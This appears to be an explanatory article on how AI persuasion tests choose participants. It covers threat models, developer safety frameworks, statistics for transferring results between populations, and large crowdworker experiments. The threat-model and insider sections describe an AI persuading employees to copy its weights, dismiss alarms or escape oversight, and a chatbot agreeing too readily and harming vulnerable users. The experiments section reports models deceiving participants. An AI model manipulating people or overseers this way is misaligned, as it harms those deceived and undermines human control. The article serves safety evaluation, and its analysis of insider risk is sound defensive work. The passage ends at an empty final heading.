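# Choosing target populations for AI persuasion tests: crowdworkers, experts, vulnerable users and insiders

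## What an AI persuasion test measures and which harms it is meant to warn of

An AI persuasion test is a study of how far an AI system, usually a chatbot, changes what people believe or do. University researchers, government institutes and the companies that build the systems all run such tests, partly as ordinary social science and partly because they worry about harm. Some developers treat the power to influence people as a possible source of severe harm, in the same documents that cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most tests recruit crowdworkers, people who are paid per task through an online platform, for example to fill in surveys. But the feared harms often involve other people, such as a pensioner talking to a phone scammer, a government minister, a person in a mental health crisis, or an engineer who can copy a company's most valuable model.

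Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes it as covering models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts", likely causing additional harm at severe scale. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative pointed to a new suite of evaluations with human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) then presented the method and the results for 10,101 people, all recruited through crowd-working platforms.

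Akbulut and colleagues look for small, ostensible harms as a sign of larger ones, because no ethical experiment can inflict real harm on its participants. This approach substitutes available people for the people at risk and mild outcomes for grave ones, and a larger sample would not remove either substitution. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions about the same research that behaviour in a controlled laboratory setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the world.

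### Persuasion, manipulation and the people on the receiving end

Persuasion, as this literature broadly uses the term, is any influence aimed at changing a belief or an action, whether through sound argument or lies. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues list exploiting cognitive biases and misrepresenting information as two ways to manipulate someone, and they treat deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Coercion falls outside these definitions because it removes options without changing how the person judges them. King illustrates the difference between manipulation and other persuasion with two chatbots that advise on a healthcare decision. One supplies facts that help the patient choose well, and the other uses fear to push the patient into a bad choice.

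The target is the person whose beliefs or actions the AI tries to change. The test population is the people researchers recruit, observe or simulate. When researchers cannot test the targets directly and study a different group instead, that group is a proxy. Whether crowdworkers are a proxy depends on the harm. Many of them vote, so a study of political messages reaches some of its real targets. Hardly any of them have access to an AI company's servers, so they are a remote proxy for people who do.

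Researchers also distinguish an AI persuader's efficacy, which is how much the target changes, from its propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. A model can use flattery and fear in every message without convincing anyone, or change opinions substantially with accurate facts. Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a developer cannot infer the effect on people by counting manipulative phrases in transcripts.

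### The basic experiment

Most efficacy tests share a simple skeleton. The researchers ask each participant for an opinion, say on a proposed tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then assign participants at random either to converse with an AI system that argues for one side or to join a control group that does something else. Afterwards everybody answers the opinion question again. The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between the people who met the AI persuader and the comparison group. With before-and-after measurements, researchers can estimate it as

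$$\hat{\tau} = \left(\bar{Y}^{\text{AI}}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}^{\text{AI}}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(\bar{Y}^{\text{control}}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}^{\text{control}}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

where each $\bar{Y}$ is a group's mean answer. Suppose the AI group moves from 48 to 57 and the control group from 48 to 51. The estimated effect is 6 points. The control group's 3 points matter because people drift when a researcher makes them think about a topic twice, and without the comparison the AI would get the credit for the drift. Random assignment does the remaining work: it makes the two groups alike on average, so that the conversation is the only systematic difference between them.

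The meaning of the 6 points depends on what the control group sees. If its members see nothing about the tax, the 6 points are the AI's effect compared with no information. If they read a one-sided leaflet, the figure shows how much more the AI persuades people than the leaflet does, which is a harder comparison and usually a more useful one. Akbulut and colleagues made the harder comparison by giving their control group slanted, static information cards. This fits the wording of the threshold in the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), where "additional" harm means additional to a baseline without generative AI.

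Some researchers add a behavioural measure after the opinion question, such as a chance to sign a petition or give away part of one's payment. This brings the test closer to the harms, because a change in opinion nearly always does harm only when it leads someone to act.

The average effect measured in a persuasion test has two limits, whoever the participants are. First, it does not separate manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, since a participant may have changed their mind because of a trick or because of a good point. Second, it does not show how the effect was spread across participants. The average is 6 points if everyone moved 6 points, but also if one participant in ten moved 60 and the rest did not move. The difference may not matter much to someone who wants to win a referendum, but it matters a great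 deal to a thief who needs only one person to open a door.

### Five threat models

A threat model describes who is persuading (someone using an AI, or the AI itself), whom the persuasion targets, what it is meant to make them do, and what harm follows. Five threat models cover most of what people fear from AI persuasion.

| Threat model | Persuader | Target | Action wanted | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
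| Mass political influence | A state, party or campaign that operates a model | Voters and the wider public | Vote, abstain, support or oppose a policy | A distorted election or public decision |
| Fraud | A criminal who uses a model to write or speak | Anyone with money, or with authority to pay it out | Transfer money, reveal a password | Financial loss |
| Harm to vulnerable users | Often the chatbot itself, with no human schemer behind it | A user whose age, health, isolation or circumstances raise the danger | Often nothing definite; in some cases simply to keep talking | Self-harm, worsening illness, dependence |
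| Influence on officials or experts | A foreign state, a company, or a model that gives advice | A minister, judge, regulator, doctor or other professional in their own field | Approve, sign, prescribe, look away | A bad decision that binds or injures many other people |
| Influence on insiders and overseers | An outside attacker with a model, or a model that pursues aims of its own | A developer's employee with privileged access, or a person who can stop an AI system | Copy out the model, grant a permission, dismiss an alarm | Theft of a model, or loss of control over one |

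An insider here is an employee or contractor of an AI developer who has privileged access, for instance to model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. An overseer, who may also be an insider, is a person who reviews, approves or can stop what an AI system does.

The threat models differ most in leverage, which is how much harm one persuaded person can cause or permit. A rough sum shows where it enters:

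$$\text{expected harm} \approx \sum_i p_i L_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that target $i$ does what the persuader wants, and $L_i$ is that target's leverage. An experiment gives evidence about $p_i$ for its own participants, but that evidence is indirect if the experiment measured only opinion. It gives no evidence about $L_i$, which has to come from other knowledge, such as who can sign what and how many signatures a decision needs.

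In mass political influence, every $L_i$ is roughly equal and too small to detect, so harm grows with the number of people moved. If a chatbot reaches ten million voters and changes the vote of one in a hundred, it changes 100,000 votes, which is enough to decide a close election but not a landslide. An average effect is the right kind of measure for this threat model, and even a small one can matter if the reach is large.

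Fraud does harm from the first victim, and the total harm grows with the number of victims. A fraudster doesn't need to persuade the average person. If one recipient in a thousand pays, a million messages yield a thousand victims, but a test on a few hundred ordinary participants would probably find nobody who paid. The loss also depends on how much money a victim controls. A clerk who can release a company's payments may lose more in one transfer than a thousand private victims together.

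Persuading a single vulnerable user can cause harm, because that user bears it. The total harm still depends on how many such people use the product, and serious cases can be too rare for the usual experiment to detect. If a chatbot with 100 million users seriously harms one in 100,000, it injures a thousand people. A random sample of 10,000 of those users would contain, on average, a tenth of a case, and an ethics board would have screened out the people most at risk beforehand. The persuader's column in the table is also unusual for this group, because nobody has to want the outcome. A system that agrees too readily with whatever a user believes can do the damage without any goal that involves that user.

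Officials and experts hold positions in which one person's decision can affect many others. A regulator who approves an unsafe product, for example, exposes everyone who buys it. Committees, appeals and second opinions partly limit this leverage, so a persuader may have to convince one person or a majority of a nine-member panel, but never millions of people. The average effect measured in the general public is informative about this danger only if professionals respond to persuasion in their own field roughly as the public does.

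Influence on insiders and overseers is the extreme case. If any one of $n$ employees could copy out a model's weights, and each independently had a probability $p$ of agreeing to do it, the chance that at least one agreed would be $1-(1-p)^n$. With 200 such employees and $p$ at one per cent, that chance is about 87 per cent. The figures are invented and the independence is doubtful, but the example shows how a persuader who fails with 99 people in 100 could still be very dangerous. An employee who refuses may report the approach, which would make further attempts much harder. Standard persuasion tests do not measure reporting. Companies can also require several people to agree. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes multi-party approval among the controls on access to unreleased weights. If two people had to consent, and each independently had a one per cent chance of agreeing,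 the chance that a given pair both agreed would be one in 10,000. It would be higher if the first person helped persuade the second.

### What the official documents name

In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated its framework to version 3.1 and kept the harmful manipulation threshold. A model reaches this threshold when it can systematically and greatly shift what its users think and do in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified, so that additional harm at severe scale could reasonably follow. The company labels the threshold "exploratory" and says it may revise it substantially. Version 3.1 also added lower warning levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, for weapons risks and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation.

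The threshold specifies neither a target nor a test population. It refers to "identified" contexts but does not list them; Akbulut and colleagues chose to study public policy, finance and health. The surrounding text suggests what the company has in mind. Manipulation appears in the chapter on misuse, so the persuader is a person who uses the model to manipulate others. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict security for models at this level, on the grounds that the harm would unfold slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. That reasoning fits mass political influence and perhaps widespread fraud, but it fits a persuaded insider poorly, because a model can be stolen in an afternoon and public awareness campaigns would not undo the theft.

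Insiders do appear elsewhere in the framework. The recommended security level calls for measures such as background checks and dedicated insider-risk teams, and Google DeepMind judges that its baseline controls already deal with misuse by its own staff. In both places, the company treats insiders as possible wrongdoers rather than as people a model might talk into wrongdoing, although the same controls would help against that too. The framework refers to overseers only implicitly, in a separate warning level for models stealthy enough to get around basic oversight mechanisms. Google DeepMind does not specify whether persuading a human reviewer would count as getting around oversight.

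OpenAI has moved in the other direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta, was the counterpart to Google DeepMind's document and listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks. The most severe level was a model that could "convince almost anyone", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Taken literally, that threshold covers the targets in all five threat models, including ministers and security engineers, and an average result across crowdworkers could not have shown that a model had reached it.

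In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked risk category. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says that persuasion does not meet the criteria, without specifying which one it fails, and that many of the problems need societal solutions. It instead handles persuasion through its Model Spec (the public document on how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk category and towards treating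 it as a broader societal and regulatory issue. The blogger thezvi found OpenAI's argument wholly unconvincing.

The exclusion is easier to defend for some threat models than for others. Political influence works slowly and opponents can answer it, so it plausibly fails the test of immediacy. It is harder to exclude the persuasion of insiders on that ground. The 2025 framework still covers some persuasion under "long-range autonomy", a research area in which OpenAI includes successful social engineering, or tricking people into giving access. Persuading someone is then one step in, say, a cyberattack, but OpenAI doesn't specify a population for testing that step. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a further revision of the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the plans there concern monitoring, alignment and security, not persuasion. OpenAI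 also reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

European rules have given OpenAI a new reason to assess persuasion. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter describe the Code as voluntary and the chapter as a tool for providers of the most advanced models. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company that follows the chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues read both the Code and the Act, which also restricts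 the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. A regulator who uses that definition will want evidence of efficacy more than counts of manipulative phrases, and efficacy depends on who the target is.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both the Code and a Californian law. The framework covers harmful manipulation, and its examples closely match mass political influence: influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. It sets out capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release often suits these risks better than evaluation before it. The company evidently does not think the Code requires a persuasion experiment, let alone one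 on a particular population.

Monitoring is also limited, because a company sees only the accounts that use its model. In an influence operation, those accounts belong to the persuader. The targets read the output on other platforms, where the company can at best guess whether it changed their minds. A vulnerable user, by contrast, is both the target and the person typing, so the conversation itself may show the harm as it develops.

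## When a result from one group of people applies to another

Medical researchers faced the problem of unrepresentative participants long before anyone tested chatbots for persuasion. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) points out that cancer trials widely underrepresent African Americans, even though they face a higher risk of many cancers. A doctor with African American patients has to decide how far a result from other people applies to them. Someone worried about AI persuading ministers faces much the same question when reading a test on crowdworkers.

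Statisticians say a study has internal validity if its estimate is right for the kind of people who took part, and external validity if the estimate is also right for another group or setting of interest. Random assignment secures internal validity but doesn't improve external validity. Degtiar and Rose also separate generalisability, where the participants belong to the target group, from transportability, where at least some participants come from outside it. Applying a result from American crowdworkers to American voters is mostly generalising, while applying it to employees who can copy a model's weights is transporting.

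*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) defines a finding as generalisable when researchers can estimate the effect on the target group from the original trial and background information about that group, without running a second trial on it. This would be very useful for AI persuasion tests, because researchers will not randomise people in a mental health crisis to a manipulative chatbot.

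### The transport formula

The method is to sort people into types, estimate the effect on each type, and average the results again using the target group's proportions. In words, the target group's effect is the sum, over types of person, of the effect on that type times its share of the target group. In symbols:

$$\tau_T = \sum_x \tau(x)\,P_T(x)$$

Here $x$ is a type of person, $\tau(x)$ is the treatment effect on that type, and $P_T(x)$ is the type's share of the target group $T$. The types have to capture the effect modifiers, the traits that change the size of the effect.

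Take an invented example. A chatbot argues for a new tax and moves less informed people by 8 points and well-informed people by 2.

| Type of person | Effect | Share of online panel | Share of officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less informed | 8 points | 70% | 10% |
| Well informed | 2 points | 30% | 90% |
| Average effect | | 6.2 points | 2.6 points |

The panel's average effect is $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 2 = 6.2$, and the officials' is $0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.6$. The researchers estimated the officials' average without testing any officials, using the two effects measured in the panel (8 and 2) and the share of officials who are well informed.

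The gap between the panel's average effect, $\tau_S$, and the officials' has a formula of its own:

$$\tau_T - \tau_S = \sum_x \tau(x)\,\big[P_T(x) - P_S(x)\big]$$

where $P_S(x)$ is the type's share of the study's participants. The gap is zero if the two groups have the same make-up. It is also zero if the chatbot moves every type equally, however odd the panel. So a complaint that crowdworkers are younger or poorer than the target group is incomplete until someone gives a reason to think that age or income changes how far people move. The gap can go either way, too. A panel may overstate the danger to officials and understate the danger to lonely teenagers.

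The ranking of two models, and not just the size of their effects, can differ between a panel and officials. Suppose 70% of the panel but only 10% of officials are less informed about the topic. An older model moves less informed people by 8 points and well-informed people by 2. A newer model moves them by 9 and 1, perhaps because it has learned a breezier style. The newer model then moves the panel more on average (6.6 points against 6.2) but officials less (1.8 against 2.6).

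The formula requires data that persuasion researchers often won't have. *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers’ needs* notes that the method requires background data on individuals in both the trial and the target group, which is a reason for researchers to record possible effect modifiers when they run the trial. If they don't record how informed the participants in a persuasion test are, nobody can reweight the results by information later. Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, address the case where a modifier was measured in the trial but not in the target group. A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under a range of assumptions about the missing figure. In the tax example, if a share $p$ of officials is less informed, the effect on officials is $2 + 6p$ points. Even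 if $p$ is unknown, the effect must be between 2 and 8 points, provided that information is the only effect modifier.

### Choosing the right types

Applying a result from one group to another depends on what statisticians call conditional exchangeability: people of the same type respond alike, on average, whether they belong to the study or to the target group. Researchers must have measured every effect modifier on which the two groups differ. If they measure only how well informed people are, for example, well-informed crowdworkers must respond the same way, on average, as well-informed ministers.

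In a standard example from *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), researchers run a trial in Los Angeles, estimate the effect for each age group, and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can weight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages. Now suppose they recorded language skill instead of age, as a proxy for it. *External Validity* (2015) considers the case where the two cities have identical age distributions but New Yorkers acquire language skills younger. The skill scores differ between the cities, but skill does not affect the outcome, so reweighting by skill would introduce an error, and the researchers should leave the Los Angeles result as it is. They cannot tell which procedure is right from the data alone, so they have to know,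 or assume, what causes what.

Researchers can make the same mistake with persuasion tests. Perhaps well-informed panel members moved only 2 points because they had already made up their minds, not because of their knowledge. Officials who have been thoroughly briefed on a new technology may know a lot about it but have no settled view. Weighting by knowledge would predict an effect near 2 points for them, when the true effect could be nearer 8. The guide *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, from the research network EGAP, warns that extrapolating to a different population or context "is not a mechanical process" and calls for relevant theory. Here, the theory must explain why some people resist a chatbot, which a table of demographic averages cannot do.

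Predictions for another group also depend on whether the effect is treated as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of crowdworkers who give away a harmless piece of confidential information from 10% to 20%. This result fits both an effect that adds ten percentage points and one that doubles the rate. If 0.1% of employees would give away a real secret without any AI, adding ten points predicts that about 10% would do so under persuasion, while doubling the rate predicts 0.2%.

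### Why reweighting needs overlap

Reweighting can only give more weight to people who are already in the study, so the test population must include people like the intended targets. This condition is called overlap. Degtiar and Rose call it positivity of selection, meaning that every type of person in the target group must have some chance of entering the study.

Return to the officials, and suppose now that 60% of them are specialists who have worked on this tax for years, 30% are well informed in the ordinary way, and 10% are less informed. The panel contains no specialists. The formula then gives

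$$\tau_T = 0.1 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.6 \times \tau(\text{specialist}) = 1.4 + 0.6\,\tau(\text{specialist})$$

and the experiment contains no information about the last term. If specialists could move anywhere between 5 points away from the chatbot's position and 10 points towards it, the effect on officials lies somewhere between −1.6 and 7.4 points. Recruiting another 50,000 crowdworkers would sharpen the 8 and the 2 and leave this range where it is.

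A panel with only a few specialists is hardly better. If two of 10,000 participants are specialists and specialists make up 60% of the target group, the researcher must count each of the two 3,000 times, so one unusual response could change the conclusion. An analyst can also assume how the effect changes with expertise and extend that pattern to specialists. Degtiar and Rose note that such assumptions, built into a statistical model, can replace strict overlap. A straight line through the two known effects drops by 6 points per step of expertise and puts specialists at −4, which would mean the chatbot pushes them away from its position. A curve that flattens out puts them at about 2. An analyst can't determine from the panel's data which of the two is right.

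Insiders pose a more serious problem than a shortage of data. Degtiar and Rose explain that when researchers transport a result, they cannot adjust for a trait that completely separates the study group from the target group, such as hospital type when the trial ran only in teaching hospitals and the target patients attend community clinics. Privileged access to model weights is such a trait. Employees who have it may have passed background checks, know how these models work, and stand to lose a career. If any of this changes how they respond, no weighting of crowdworkers will reproduce it. It might still be reasonable to assume that access makes no difference among people of the same age, knowledge and so on, but any conclusion about insiders would then depend on that assumption.

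*Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, describes feasibility assessments that analysts carry out before applying an estimate from one group to another. They ask whether the study measured the effect modifiers, whether the two groups overlap on them, and whether the other conditions plausibly hold for this pair of groups. The assessment would often support applying results between a large online panel and voters, but would usually rule this out for insiders.

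### Setting, stakes and length of contact

So far, only the people have differed between the study and the target. Degtiar and Rose list three other differences that can cause problems, in the setting, the treatment and the outcome. Most transport methods assume these differences don't exist, but all three arise in persuasion tests.

In a typical test, a participant who knows they are in a study talks to a chatbot for a few minutes, then moves a slider to report an opinion. A real target might talk to the same assistant every day for a year, believe it is on their side, and then sign a document. The treatment differs because the contact is longer and includes a relationship, the outcome differs because moving a slider has no consequences, and the setting differs because a person at work has colleagues, rules and a boss. The persuader may also be stronger than the one in the test. *What AI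 evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) considers it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to draw out everything a system can do.

Setting, stakes and length of contact can therefore be effect modifiers, just as a person's knowledge can. They are harder to handle because they usually don't vary within a study. Every participant gets, for example, the same ten minutes and the same trivial stakes. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, examine this problem in experiments on microcredit, small loans to poor households, in several countries. Interest rates, loan sizes and promotion differ between countries, and the aim is to predict the effect in Bosnia from results in six others. Six countries yield at most five independent comparisons, but the analysis has nine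 country-level terms, so at least four combinations of these terms remain undetermined even if each country's result is known exactly. Studying more borrowers in each country makes its result more precise but adds no comparisons between countries.

A smaller version of their argument, with invented numbers, fits persuasion. Write the effect as

$$\tau(s, l) = \tau_0 + s\,\theta_{\text{stakes}} + l\,\theta_{\text{length}}$$

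where $s$ is 1 for high stakes and 0 for low, $l$ is 1 for long contact and 0 for short, and each $\theta$ is the number of points that the feature adds or removes. One experiment uses low stakes and short contact and finds 6 points. Another uses high stakes and long contact and also finds 6. It is tempting to conclude that circumstances make no difference. But the two results show only that $\theta_{\text{stakes}} + \theta_{\text{length}} = 0$. Perhaps both are zero. Perhaps long contact adds 5 points and high stakes take 5 away.

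For a user who chats for months about something that seems to have low stakes, the effect is $6 + \theta_{\text{length}}$, and the experiments don't determine $\theta_{\text{length}}$. Boyarsky and colleagues respond by stating assumptions and calculating the range of effects that each allows. If neither length of contact nor stakes can change the effect by more than 5 points, the effect on this user lies between 1 and 11. If, in addition, high stakes never make people easier to persuade, it lies between 6 and 11.

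The extra assumption may be wrong, even though it seems sensible that people would think harder when more depends on the answer. Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, because users might be more susceptible there. A frightened person with a lot to lose may deliberate less. Until somebody measures whether higher stakes make people more or less susceptible, an analyst who relies on the assumption risks underestimating the danger.

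Researchers can solve this problem by deliberately varying the circumstances of their experiments. In the example, a third experiment with long contact and low stakes would separate the effect of contact length from the effect of stakes. It could be small, because 200 participants in a new setting can be more informative than another 20,000 in the old one.

### Averages and rare people

Even if a study's average effect applies exactly to another population, it can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that 0.2% of people have a trait that makes them very easy to persuade (these figures are again illustrative). A study with 10,000 participants will include about 20 of them. If the AI moves those 20 by 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and has no effect on anyone else, the study's average rises by only $0.002 \times 30 = 0.06$ points.

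Researchers would not notice an average effect of 0.06 points in an experiment with 5,000 people in each group. If people's answers change with a standard deviation of 25 points (a rough measure of how widely the changes are spread), the standard error is about 0.5 points, or eight times the effect. To detect the effect reliably, meaning four times in five at the usual level of significance, they would need around 2.7 million people per group. Even then, they might well report such a small average effect as reassuring.

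Researchers would do better to analyze the 20 people separately, if they knew which trait mattered and had asked about it. With ten in each group, the standard error is about 11 points, so a 30-point effect would probably be detectable. But researchers seldom know the trait in advance, and if they test 100 traits that make no difference, about five will look significant by chance. If the trait is something like a recent psychotic episode, a careful ethics board will have excluded those people, so overlap fails because the sample contains none of them.

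Recruiting people who have the trait is much more efficient. Degtiar and Rose mention purposive sampling, in which researchers deliberately choose participants for representation or variety, and selecting participants by groups defined by effect modifiers. With 100 people in each group, all of whom have the trait, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points. Researchers could then use 200 participants to answer the question that the study of 10,000 could not.

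A similar problem arises when some people could do more damage if persuaded, even if they are no easier to persuade. In a finance department of 100 people where only one can release large payments, an AI that persuades the other 99 has a 99% success rate but steals nothing, while an AI that persuades only the one with authority has a 1% success rate and could steal a large sum. Researchers who know who holds that authority can at least report results for such people separately, but they usually haven't recruited any.

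### Small pools

When one success is enough, halving the 1% chance assumed earlier for each insider reduces the overall risk by less than half. If each of 200 insiders independently has a 0.5% chance of giving way, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63%.

Suppose a laboratory tries to persuade 200 people who resemble insiders to break a serious rule, and all 200 refuse. If each person has a probability $p$ of agreeing, the probability of 200 refusals is $(1-p)^{200}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1.5%, so the 95% upper bound on $p$ is about 1.5%. (By the rule of three, the bound after $n$ trials with no successes is about $3/n$.) The result is therefore compatible with a 95% chance that at least one person in a pool of 200 insiders would agree. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, the laboratory would need nearly 12,000 refusals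 without a single success.

All these figures assume independence, and dropping that assumption can push them in either direction.

Differences between employees make the attacker more likely to succeed. If the 200 employees decide separately and their average chance of agreeing is 0.5%, the chance that at least one agrees is lowest, at 63%, when they are all equally likely to agree. Any variation raises it. For example, if one employee would certainly agree and the other 199 never would, the average is still 0.5%, but an attacker who approaches everyone always succeeds. An attacker who can guess which employee would agree needs only one approach.

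Shared circumstances instead lower the chance that at least one employee agrees. Suppose staff are persuadable only when they are furious with management, which happens one year in ten. In a bad year each has a 5% chance of agreeing, and in other years none. Averaged over years, the chance per person is again 0.5%, but the chance that at least one agrees in a given year is only about 10%. In a bad year, however, around ten employees agree at once. This weakens a rule that requires two people to consent, because the chance that a particular pair both agree is one in 4,000, compared with one in 40,000 if they decided independently. A test run in a calm year would find no persuadable staff, however many it included.

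An employee who refuses can also end the campaign by reporting it. Say the attacker approaches 200 employees one by one, each has a 0.5% chance of agreeing, and one in ten of those who refuse reports the approach to a security team that shuts everything down. The attacker then succeeds about 5% of the time, compared with 63% if nobody reports. In this example, employees' willingness to report protects the company far more than any plausible improvement in their resistance to persuasion would. It protects much less against an attacker who approaches all 200 on the same afternoon.

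Besides the success rate, a developer would have to find out how much employees differ, what they have in common, and what they do after saying no.

### The argument over DeepMind's early tests

Some of these points came up in 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is much discussed, after Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) published a set of dangerous-capability tests that included persuasion. One critic would have been tempted to move the persuasion tests to an appendix, with a note that they needed more work. The critic's main objection was that in the cases that seemed most worrying, much of the difficulty would lie in deciding exactly whom to influence and what to get them to do. An experimenter who supplies both the participant and the goal has done that part for the model. This objection had little to do with who the participants were.

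Another participant defended the tests and asked whether the critic had a particular danger in mind, such as a model copying itself out of the company. The defender argued that persuasion has many uses, and that in other threat models humans can choose the targets and the aim. The critic replied that the concern was an AI acting mostly on its own, whether to escape or to steer the laboratory or the world. The critic accepted that a human could make those choices in something like a mass campaign to swing votes.

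Both are right about their own cases. *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk from Google DeepMind, mentions fringe groups that recruit new members, large social engineering campaigns, and states that interfere in elections. In each case an organisation already knows roughly whom it wants and what for, so a test that holds the target and the goal fixed measures what the AI would contribute. When an autonomous AI chooses its own targets, the calculation changes. The transport formula weights each type by its share of the target group, as though the persuader met people at random. A persuader who can tell the types apart can approach only the most favourable one, which then gets all the weight. Among the officials in the tax example, that raises the effect from 2.6 points to 8 without any improvement in argument. In the pool of 200 with one weak employee, it raises the chance of success from one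 in 200 to certainty. Researchers could also test skill at picking targets separately, without persuading anyone.

The critic's further doubt is harder to answer. Even for political persuasion, there seemed to be no strong account of how success on these tests would correspond to success in politics, and it might be better to test politics directly. The defender was also sceptical about how much one could conclude from the tests, but thought them well worth reporting. The defender allowed that a more specific test might be better for a danger such as targeted recruitment to violent ideologies, but thought simplicity, generality and low cost were reasonable aims too. The critic ended up unsure about the publishing question and did not press it.

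Cheap tests are easiest to defend as early warnings. The post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that a developer can safely use an easier test as long as a model is sure to reach that test's threshold before it reaches the real one's. If the relation between the two tests is unpredictable, the developer has to set the easier test's threshold lower. A crowdworker test can give early warning for the officials in the tax example, because the panel's views shift more than the officials' do. A model that does not persuade the panel will not persuade the officials. The test cannot do this for the trait held by 0.2% of people, because the panel's average shift stays near zero while a few people move by 30 points. Nobody yet knows how low the threshold would have to be for insiders, since setting it requires some measurement of how they compare with crowdworkers.

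## Experiments on paid online participants

The 2024 tests by Phuong and colleagues, which were the subject of that argument on LessWrong, were small. Paid participants chatted with Gemini 1.0 models that tried to befriend them, get them to click a suspicious link, talk them into giving away bonus money or convince them of something false. Several of these tasks resembled steps in an attack. Since then, researchers have mostly continued to use paid participants but have studied a simpler question, whether a chatbot can change someone's mind about politics. Their samples have been large enough to compare models, prompts and countries.

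### Opinions on politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. The team, from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities, recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants. Participants rated a political statement before and after two to ten rounds of messages with a language model that argued for a set position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. The three experiments used 19 models and 707 statements. Participants could leave after two rounds and keep their fee, but on average they stayed for seven rounds and nine minutes.

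The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. The difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained the model after pretraining, since the two versions are likely the same size. The researchers produced a similar gain themselves with a small open model. At every turn, they had a second model score at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive, which raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. Instructions also mattered. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while models told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence moved them 10.6.

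Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining every feature that increased persuasion had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring the argument to a participant's stated view, age, party and other details added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. This is good evidence against the fear that a political campaign could multiply its influence by feeding voter files to a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who knows that a particular engineer is in debt and hates his manager, because the models in the experiment had no information that useful.

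About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk online with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

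Perhaps the effect was smaller in the US because Americans had already heard so much about Trump. The effect in one country was more than twice that in another, even though the task and the kind of participant were roughly the same. A campaign manager in a fourth country could not use any of the three results to predict the likely effect there. But the researchers did not need a proxy for voters, because they tested voters shortly before an election.

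### AI against human persuaders

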